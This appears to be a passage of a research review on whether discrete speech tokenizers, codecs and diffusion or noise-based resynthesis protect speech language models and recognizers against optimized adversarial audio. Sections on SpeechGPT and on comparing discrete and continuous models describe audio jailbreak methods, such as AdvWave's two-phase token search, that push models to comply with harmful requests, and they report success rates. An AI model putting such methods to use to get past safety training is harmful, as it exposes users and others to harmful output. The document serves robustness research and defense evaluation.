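Speech language models that use discrete tokens have a lossy step built in, the tokenizer, but there is no good evidence yet that it protects them against optimized attacks. Most of the results that make tokenizers look robust come from tests with random noise, or with attackers who had no gradient through the codebook. ROSETok, a tokenizer trained to resist attacks, did much better than the others, but its developers did not attack it through its own encoder.

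### How a built-in tokenizer differs from an external codec

An external codec rebuilds a waveform, which the model then processes like any other recording. A built-in tokenizer skips this step and passes the indices of the chosen codebook entries directly to the language model, which processes them much as it does words. The language model was trained on these tokens, so they are its normal input.

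A tokenizer can also discard much more than a codec, because people don't have to listen to its output. The tokenizer described earlier produces 325 bits a second, about a fourteenth as many as EnCodec with six codebooks.

A speech language model's tokenizer is fixed, which is a drawback for a defender. A defender can replace an external codec, or pick a random bitrate for each recording, without changing the model. But a language model has learned what each token number stands for, so changing the tokenizer means retraining the model. An attacker who has the weights therefore knows exactly how the tokenizer will process the audio. The tokenizer also can't detect attacks the way WaveGuard does, because the model has no untokenized version of the recording to compare with the tokenized one.

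### Do small changes leave the tokens alone?

A tokenizer might act as a defense because it maps many slightly different sounds to the same token. If a perturbation leaves every frame closest to the same codebook entry as before, the language model's input doesn't change. With a continuous encoder, almost every perturbation would change that input at least slightly.

Ordinary tokenizers are not very stable, even without an attacker. *StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that tokens can change drastically under noise faint enough to leave the speech perfectly intelligible. Researchers measure this change with unit edit distance, which works like word error rate but compares the tokens of a distorted recording with those of the clean one. In *DC-Spin* (2024), added noise gave a distance of 50.6% for tokens made by k-means, a simple method that groups similar frames, and 13.5%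 for the best tokenizer tested.

Song and colleagues' own tokenizer, StableToken, processes the audio in several parallel branches. Each branch outputs a token as a string of bits, and a majority vote across branches sets each bit of the final token. If three branches output 101, 100 and 111, the result is 101. Voting corrects random errors that affect only one branch, but an attacker can optimize a perturbation to cause errors in most branches at once. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) reports another tokenizer that roughly halves the unit edit distance compared with its baselines, again under noise.

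One argument against tokenizers as a defense is that a small change can push a frame across a boundary. The language model then receives a different symbol, with nothing to indicate that the sound was a borderline case. With a continuous encoder, the same change might only have moved the input slightly.

A changed token does not always mislead the language model, though, because the model can use the rest of the sentence. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) provides some evidence of this from images. It examines a tokenizer that represents each image with 128 tokens, and even attacks that failed to mislead the model changed most of those tokens. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of whether an attack has worked.

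### Attacking the encoder instead of the codebook

The other argument against tokenizers is that the encoder in front of the codebook is an ordinary differentiable network. Zhang and colleagues built T-SemAttack, their attack on several encoders at once, on this. They leave the codebook out of the optimization and push the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for clean speech:

minimize Σₖ cos( fₖ(x), fₖ(x + δ) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

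Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The fₖ are four ways of representing speech: the discrete tokenizer S3Tokenizer, the encoders of Whisper and HuBERT (a network trained on unlabeled speech), and a simple hand-designed description of the spectrum. Extra penalties keep the perturbation quiet and discourage sounds that the speech would not mask.

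The attack is still fairly loud. Its perturbation limit is about 31 times the limit of 0.001 that Prescott and colleagues used in their non-adaptive tests, and its signal-to-noise ratio was 16 to 18 dB. Twenty listeners rated the altered recordings 3.0 out of 5 for audio quality and 4.3 for how well the words matched the original.

Inside S3Tokenizer, the perturbation grew from 15% of the signal's size in the waveform to 77% in the mel spectrogram and 152% in the encoder's output. After quantization, 99.7% of the tokens were different. In a separate test, random noise with the same energy as the perturbation changed 56% of the tokens. The attack optimized against S3Tokenizer, among other encoders, so this is a white-box result. It shows that a codebook's zero gradient does not stop an attacker who only wants to garble the speech.

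On English recordings of a single speaker, seven speech recognizers that the attacker had not used got between 1.9% and 3.6% of words wrong on clean speech, and between 20.0% and 63.6% on attacked speech. With random noise slightly louder than the attack, all seven had error rates below 7%.

Zhang and colleagues explain the transfer by showing that different encoders share weak directions. They extracted the main direction shared by the encoders' gradients and perturbed the audio only along it. With this perturbation, HuBERT's word error rate was 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for an attack without that direction. However, HuBERT was one of the encoders they had optimized against, so its own gradient probably helped determine the shared direction.

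The attack also raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 3.0% to 97.3%. Zhang and colleagues present this as a failure of the speech tokenizer, but they use that term for any speech front end. Qwen2-Audio uses a continuous Whisper encoder, a type the attack targeted directly, so the result is not good evidence about discrete tokens or transfer to unfamiliar models.

### Does the codebook itself help?

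To compare tokenizers, Zhang and colleagues connected each one to a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, and trained the model on clean recordings to identify the intent of spoken commands. They then tested it on clean, noisy and attacked recordings. Most tests bypassed the codebook and gave the language model the encoder's continuous output, but they tested StableToken both with and without the codebook. The table gives scores out of 100.

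| Tokenizer | Input to the language model | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAC | Before quantization | 28.3 | 5.6 | 14.6 |
| DAC | Before quantization | 25.1 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| X-Codec 2 | Before quantization | 20.1 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer | Before quantization | 54.1 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| XY-Tokenizer | Before quantization | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken | Before quantization | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
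| StableToken | After quantization | 91.0 | 89.5 | 27.9 |

StableToken provides the closest available comparison of continuous and discrete input under the same attack, because both versions use the same encoder. Quantization did not help, since the discrete version scored lower on clean speech and lost 63.1 points under attack, compared with 61.7 for the continuous version. StableToken was stable under random noise but not under the optimized perturbation, even though the attack did not use its gradients.

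We can learn little about robustness from the first three tokenizers because their scores were already low on clean speech. DAC and SNAC even scored worse under random noise than under attack.

Discrete tokens also seem to do worse than continuous features under natural noise. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* compares the two, both derived from HuBERT, in the same language model, using recordings with varied accents, distant microphones and background noise. The discrete tokens did consistently worse. Extra training data raised their accuracy on one set of spoken commands from 57.0% to 66.4% but barely helped the continuous features, which suggests that the model with discrete input depends more on training in similar conditions.

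### Getting around SpeechGPT's codebook

To make a model comply with a harmful request, an attacker needs suitable tokens, not just wrong ones. SpeechGPT, an early discrete-token model, assigns each frame to the nearest k-means cluster center, which gives the attacker no useful gradient. *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) gets around this by splitting the problem into two phases.

The attacker first ignores the sound and searches for a sequence of audio tokens that makes the language model start to comply. The attacker then optimizes a waveform to produce those tokens, using a loss that pulls each frame's encoder output toward the chosen cluster center and away from the others. The loss uses distances measured before the codebook lookup, so its gradient can be computed normally. The optimized audio comes after the spoken request and sounds like a noise such as a car horn.

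The attack raised SpeechGPT's rate of harmful answers from 5.3% to 60.3%. The best of three jailbreaks written for text models and read aloud reached 17.0%. *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) describes another attack, which adds tokens to the end of a request, improves them by greedy search and then turns the sequence back into audio. SpeechGPT's apparent resistance to gradient attacks was therefore largely due to the lack of a usable gradient.

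Both methods add new sound instead of slightly altering the speech, so neither tests whether tokens stay the same under a small perturbation. A perfectly stable tokenizer could still be vulnerable to these attacks if some sound produces the tokens the attacker wants.

### Comparing discrete and continuous models

No 2025 or 2026 study appears to compare discrete-token and continuous-encoder versions of the same speech language model using attacks optimized through each version. The available comparisons are between models that also differ in their underlying language model, training data and safety training.

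Chen, Song and colleagues (*AudioJailbreak*, 2025) optimized spoken harmful requests on eight continuous models, then tested them on other models. They attacked the discrete models only by transfer because they could not compute those models' exact gradients. In the table below, the transfer column gives the range of success rates across the models used to make the attack, excluding requests that worked unaltered. The two columns before it come from Kang and colleagues, who used a larger set of requests and a different judge.

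| Model | Input | Unaltered request | Attack on the model itself | Transfer from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | Discrete | 5.3% | 60.3% | 1.4–5.0% |
| ICHIGO | Discrete | – | – | 14.8–37.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous | 1.5% | 88.4% | 0–1.8% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous | 52.3% | 75.1% | 10.7–28.6% |

Transfer success rates do not differ consistently between the two designs. SpeechGPT resisted transferred attacks well, but Qwen2-Audio resisted them better, and ICHIGO did worse than both. A low transfer rate is weak evidence of how a model would do against a direct attack. Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded in 83.6% of attempts when they optimized it on Qwen2-Audio itself.

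SpeechGPT had the lowest success rate under Kang and colleagues' direct attack, which they attribute to its extensive instruction tuning, not to its tokens. The two-phase method they used on SpeechGPT could also be weaker than the direct optimization they used on continuous models, since the first phase may choose tokens that the second cannot produce.

In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a different argument for discrete tokens, suggesting that a model trained on mixed text and audio tokens carries over more of the safety training it received on text. The three discrete models they tested gave harmful answers to about 20% to 27% of plainly spoken harmful requests, while the seven open continuous models ranged from 7% for Qwen2-Audio to 59% for LLaMA-Omni. Training seems to matter more than the type of input, and Peng and colleagues attribute Qwen2-Audio's result to better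 alignment. Their main tests used reworded requests and ordinary audio edits, so the results do not show whether a codebook stops an optimized perturbation.

Some researchers leave out discrete-token models because these models are awkward to attack. Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, chose four models whose audio processing lets gradients through. This is sensible for studying attacks, but it means that discrete-token models have faced fewer strong tests.

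### Training a tokenizer to resist attacks

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the tokenizer itself more robust. ROSETok has DAC's general design, with nine codebooks. They trained it on 96,700 hours of English and Chinese speech with random noise added, and asked it to rebuild the clean recording. At the same time, they trained its encoder to match the output of Whisper's encoder for the clean speech:

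loss = 1 − cos( z(x + noise), w(x) )

Here z is ROSETok's encoder and w is Whisper's, which stays fixed. ROSETok therefore learns to represent what someone said nearly the same way with or without the noise. Zhang and colleagues do not require the tokens to stay the same, since they expect a language model to handle changed tokens if the meaning is preserved.

They then fine-tuned ROSETok on 2,000 recordings altered with T-SemAttack, again using the clean versions as the target. The table shows its scores on spoken commands, as before, and the intelligibility (STOI) of the speech it rebuilt.

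| Version | Commands, clean | Commands, random noise | Commands, attack | STOI, clean | STOI, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 | 0.966 | 0.842 |
| After fine-tuning | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 | 0.945 | 0.903 |

Both versions did far better under attack than StableToken, which scored 35.0 at best. The result before fine-tuning is more informative because that version had not trained on the attack, while the fine-tuned version was tested on the same attack method it had trained on, though with different recordings.

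Fine-tuning only slightly lowered the score on clean commands but reduced the score under random noise by 3.6 points. The initial training on noise may lower the clean score more. In a smaller experiment with a simpler classifier, it lowered the clean score from 69.3 to 61.1 while raising the noisy score from 11.4 to 60.0. Matching Whisper was essential, since without it the clean score was only 7.1.

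Neither stable tokens nor a blocked gradient through the codebooks can explain ROSETok's advantage on commands, because the language model received the encoder's output before quantization. The encoder seems to have become less sensitive to this attack, but Zhang and colleagues never optimized an attack against ROSETok. An attacker with its weights could add its encoder to the list of fₖ and run T-SemAttack again, without approximating anything.

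Such an attack might reveal new weaknesses, and training on it might remove some of them. Standard adversarial training keeps generating new attacks against the current model as it learns, whereas Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ROSETok on attacks made against other encoders. Results from images are somewhat encouraging. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* reports that adversarially trained tokenizers kept their codes stable under attacks that changed most of an ordinary tokenizer's codes.

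## Can resynthesis be robust for a reason other than a blocked gradient?

Resynthesis can probably make a model harder to attack even when the attacker has a good gradient, but the main evidence comes from image codecs, where long attacks removed most of that protection. For audio, researchers can prove that adding random noise gives some protection, but the proof covers only very quiet perturbations unless the noise is loud enough to ruin recognition.

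### What a realistic decoder could do

Suppose a codec's decoder could produce only natural speech. The recognizer would then receive natural speech whatever an attacker added to the recording, and recognizers seldom transcribe natural speech incorrectly. The attacker would have to make the codec produce different words, such as "fifty" instead of "fifteen", rather than hide a signal under the speech, and anyone listening to the codec's output would hear the change.

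For resynthesis to be robust in this way, the codec's decoder would have to produce natural speech for every input an attacker might submit, including very odd ones. Its encoder would have to be stable, because otherwise an inaudible perturbation could make the codec produce a natural recording of the wrong sentence. The recognizer would also have to correctly transcribe nearly everything the decoder can produce. The image defense Defense-GAN failed to meet the equivalent of this last condition, since Athalye and colleagues found images among its network's outputs that the classifier got wrong.

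A low bitrate limits how many different outputs a codec can produce, but it doesn't guarantee that they are natural. With two codebooks, EnCodec can still choose among 2¹⁵⁰⁰ code sequences for each second of audio, and most of them would not decode to anything like speech. A low bitrate also doesn't guarantee a stable encoder. The words in a sentence take up very few bits, so a codec that preserves them always leaves an attacker some bits worth changing. Rebuilding the waveform isn't enough either. Mel-spectrogram inversion, which resisted Hussain and colleagues' adaptive attack better than rounding did, makes the rebuilt sound consistent but not necessarily natural.

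### Evidence from image codecs

Räber and colleagues argue that realistic output is what makes some learned image codecs hard to attack. They distinguish realism from low distortion. Distortion is the average difference between each image and its reconstruction. Realism measures how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble real images, whether or not each one matches its original. If a codec has discarded the texture of some leaves, a smooth green patch may give the lowest distortion, while a realistic codec invents plausible leaves. Engineers can train for both with a loss such as

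loss = bitrate + λ · distortion − β · realism

where a larger β gives more realistic output. Two of the codecs they tested, CRDR and MRIC, let the user choose the level of realism. The table shows how often a standard classifier, ResNet-50, still labeled images correctly under the most damaging attack they tried at each limit.

| Codec | Aim | No attack | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
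|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRDR | Low distortion | 46.0% | 16.3% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| CRDR | Realism | 61.7% | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| MRIC | Low distortion | 52.8% | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| MRIC | Realism | 63.1% | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |
| Hyperprior | Low distortion | 78.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HiFiC | Realism | 61.5% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| ELIC | Low distortion | 60.0% | 16.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
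| JPEG | Low distortion | 70.3% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Within CRDR and MRIC, realism improved accuracy under attack at every perturbation limit. Some of the gain came from better accuracy on unattacked images, which rose by 16 points for CRDR. But the realistic setting also kept a larger share of that accuracy under attack. At 8/255, CRDR kept 34% of it with realism and 19% without, and MRIC kept 33% and 23%. The pattern is weaker between codecs of different designs. At 4/255, ELIC did better than HiFiC, although only HiFiC was trained for realism.

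These tests ran the attack through a codec's own gradient for only ten steps, which was too few. When Räber and colleagues ran it for 400 steps on 5,000 images, accuracy at 8/255 fell to 6.5% for realistic CRDR and 1.5% for the low-distortion setting. Accuracy in the realistic setting was still falling between 200 and 400 steps. Realism made the attack harder, but with enough steps it could still fool the classifier on most images.

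### Was realism just blocking the gradient?

Räber and colleagues checked for a blocked gradient. Raising the perturbation limit or the number of attack steps made attacks on CRDR more successful, as it should with a working gradient, whereas Hyperprior's own gradient stayed useless. They also attacked realistic CRDR at 8/255 with different gradients. The codec's own gradient reduced accuracy to 23.9%, compared with 26.6% for a trained stand-in and 50.8% for the identity. If realism had blocked the gradient, the codec's own gradient should have done much worse than the stand-in.

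They then measured how unevenly the loss changes around an attacked image, because a very jagged loss makes gradients misleading. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 with low-distortion CRDR and 0.32 with realistic CRDR. The codec therefore makes the gradient less reliable, but realism doesn't reduce its reliability further.

A comparison defense applied JPEG 50 times in a row. Its accuracy was 67.9% when the attacker computed the gradient through all 50 rounds, but 7.1% when the attacker computed it through only one. Nearly all of the defense's apparent strength therefore came from the 50-round gradient being a poor guide for the attack.

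Realistic CRDR also blocks some of the gradient. The best attack at 8/255, which produced the 21.2% in the table, used the gradient from a less realistic setting of the same codec. At 16/255, attacking through the trained stand-in reduced accuracy to 8.0%, while using the codec's own gradient reduced it only to 13.9%. A better attack might narrow the gap between the two settings further.

The attacks on CRDR mostly changed the edges of objects instead of spreading noise evenly over the image, which fits the idea that an attacker has to alter what the picture shows. But when Räber and colleagues added realistic CRDR to 11 adversarially trained classifiers, it lowered accuracy for all of them at every limit. Without the codec, these classifiers kept between 39% and 51% accuracy at 8/255, well above anything in the table. One explanation they offer is that the codec discards features that robust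 classifiers have learned to use.

### Resynthesis with a diffusion model

Diffusion models produce very realistic output, so they are a natural choice for this kind of defense. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, introduced AudioPure, which first mixes random noise z into the recording:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

A smaller a means more noise. The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation before the denoising starts.

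Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on recordings of single spoken digits, with attacks limited to changing each audio sample by 0.002 of full scale. Under a 100-step adaptive attack, accuracy was 84%, compared with 71% for adversarial training and 1% for no defense. The right amount of noise to add depended on the attack. Against a ten-step attack at the same limit, accuracy was 94% with one noise step but 67% with ten, because the extra noise also erased speech. When the limit was 0.016, accuracy was 0% with one noise step and 69% with five.

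These results depend on the attacker's gradient. Storing every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so Wu and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that this method made image defenses look too strong, because its gradient depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead approximated the defense with fewer, larger denoising steps and computed the gradient directly. Accuracy with DiffPure, the image defense that AudioPure adapts, fell from 74.4% to 46.8%. For another defense, GDMP, it fell from 75.6% under a BPDA attack to 24.1%.

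Lee and Kim also proposed a stronger defense. In a test on only 64 images, Räber and colleagues attacked a simplified version of it and estimated an accuracy of about 20%, down from 70.7% without an attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles to attacking diffusion defenses: vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. An attacker can overcome all three with enough computing power. *ADBM* (2024) recommends attacking with the full gradient for 200 steps, each averaged over 20 random runs of the defense.

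AudioPure's 84% could fall in the same way. Its default setting uses only three denoising steps, so an attacker could probably compute the gradient directly. The test also covered only single words. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* describes a later system, WavePurifier, that extends the approach to longer speech.

It is also unclear how much the resynthesis contributes. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AudioPure's parts separately against an attack that ignored the defense. The attack raised a speaker verifier's equal error rate from 1.25% to 69.35%. AudioPure lowered it to 3.85%, and adding the noise without the denoising lowered it to 4.05%. In that test, nearly all the protection came from disturbing the perturbation rather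 than from rebuilding natural speech.

### What added noise can guarantee

Noise has an advantage that no codec has by itself, which is that a defender can prove how much it protects. In randomized smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation barely changes the range of noisy copies the classifier is likely to receive, so it can't change the share of each answer very much. If the top answer has probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, no perturbation can change the result as long as

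‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.99, it equals 2.33.

Testing a defense with attacks gives only an upper limit on its accuracy, because a better attack may exist, while a guarantee gives a lower limit that holds against every attack within the radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) notes that the guarantee holds only with high probability, because the defender has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies.

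Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, adapted the method to full sentences. 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different transcripts, which rules out a simple vote, so they lined up 16 transcripts and voted word by word. They also trained the recognizer, DeepSpeech2, on noisy speech.

With noise at σ = 0.02, a targeted adaptive attack needed a perturbation only 8 dB quieter than the speech, compared with 16 dB quieter against MP3 and 27 dB quieter against the unprotected recognizer. The defense also raised the word error rate on unattacked speech from 8% to 14%. Although the defense is based on a provable method, these results cover only the attacks tested.

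Olivier and Raj also proved a guarantee for transcripts. If the noisy recognizer's transcript falls within a chosen word error rate of some sentence with probability p, where p is above one half, then under any perturbation within the radius above, it will still fall within that rate more than half the time. They did not compute this guarantee for real recordings, because it would take tens of thousands of runs of the recognizer per sentence.

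The radius would have been tiny anyway. A ten-second recording has 160,000 samples, so the added noise has a total size of about 400σ, while the radius for p = 0.99 is 2.33σ. The guarantee would cover only perturbations about 45 dB quieter than the defender's noise. With σ = 0.02, that is more than 50 dB quieter than the speech. Even with no defense, the targeted attack needed a much louder perturbation, only 27 dB quieter than the speech.

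*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports guarantees for short sounds, where it is practical to run the model 10,000 times per clip. The median radius was 66 to 84 dB below the signal for spoken commands and 73 to 91 dB below for environmental sounds. By the formula, 100 times as many runs would enlarge these median radii by only about a third.

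Louder noise gives a larger guaranteed radius but makes recognition worse. Wu and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.5 (half of full scale) and a single denoising step. They could guarantee a correct answer for 40% of spoken digits within a radius of 0.25, and for only 45% at a radius of zero. A limit of 0.002 per sample allows a total change of up to about 0.25 in a one-second clip. Their ordinary version of AudioPure, which uses much less noise, scored 84% against attacks of that size, but without a guarantee.

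A codec can be part of a system with a guarantee. Park and colleagues explain that the proof still holds if the system processes the audio after adding noise, but it then covers the processing and the classifier together. A defender could therefore make several noisy copies of the audio, pass each through a codec trained to remove noise, and take a vote over the classifier's outputs. The codec would help by keeping p high, and the proof would not depend on whether an attacker can compute the codec's gradient.

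### Unusual inputs and invented words

Realism describes a codec's average output on ordinary inputs, so a very realistic codec can still fail on a few unusual inputs, which an attacker can look for. Räber and colleagues tried an attack that ignored the classifier and only pushed each reconstruction as far as possible from its input. At 8/255, it reduced accuracy with realistic CRDR only from 61.7% to 49.4%, so the codec didn't break down completely. The best attack that used the classifier reduced accuracy to 21.2%. Speech encoders may be less stable, since S3Tokenizer greatly amplified T-SemAttack's perturbation.

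A realistic decoder may also invent words, because it has to fill in something plausible when the codes don't specify a sound exactly. Invented detail is riskier in speech than in images because changing one consonant can change a word. If a speaker says "fifteen", a low-distortion codec might produce a muffled sound that a listener would recognize as unclear, while a realistic one could produce a clear "fifty". An attacker could try to cause such mistakes by pushing an ambiguous sound toward the wrong word.

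This seems uncommon at moderate bitrates. In Prescott and colleagues' non-adaptive test, Whisper got only 9% to 11% of words wrong after neural codecs at about 4.5 kbps, even on attacked recordings. The risk should grow as the bitrate falls and the decoder has to fill in more missing detail. Training the codec to preserve the words as well as the sound might help. ROSETok was trained in a similar way, to match Whisper's encoder.

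### An experiment to separate removal from a blocked gradient

A fair test on speech would change only the codec's realism. Prescott and colleagues compared codecs that also differ in design and training data, so their results can't isolate the effect of realism. An experimenter could freeze one trained encoder and its codebooks, then train two decoders, one only to minimize distortion and the other also to produce natural-sounding speech. Any recording would then produce the same codes in both systems, so any difference in errors would have to come from the decoder. To keep the comparison fair, the experimenter should fine-tune a copy of the recognizer on each decoder's output until both copies do equally well on unattacked speech.

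The experimenter should then run the same attacks on both systems, including the straight-through estimator at the codebooks, SoftVQ-PGD with a temperature suited to each codebook, and a gradient-free search. Each attack should run until more steps stop helping. Every perturbation made for one decoder should also be tried on the other. If perturbations made for the low-distortion decoder defeat the realistic one more often than direct attacks do, the realistic decoder was blocking the gradient.

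Another check is to search directly for codes that decode to speech the recognizer gets wrong, then look for a small change to the waveform that produces those codes. AdvWave used a similar two-phase method on SpeechGPT, although it added new sound to the recording.

Listeners should transcribe both the attacked recordings and the codec's output, because the recognizer's errors alone don't show whether the attack changed the speech itself or added a perturbation masked by it.

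| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Every attack fails until listeners also mishear the attacked recording | The codec removes the perturbation |
| Direct gradient attacks fail, but borrowed perturbations or other searches succeed at the same limit | The codec blocks the gradient |
| The recognizer fails, but listeners hear the right words in the codec's output | The perturbation survives the codec |
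| Listeners hear the right words in the attacked recording and the wrong ones in the codec's output | The attack makes the codec change the words |

For a small set of spoken commands, the experimenter could also add noise before the codec, take a vote and compute the guaranteed accuracy. The system's true accuracy would then lie between the guaranteed accuracy and its accuracy under the best attack. A blocked gradient could make the upper limit too high, but it couldn't affect the lower limit, because computing the guarantee takes no gradient.
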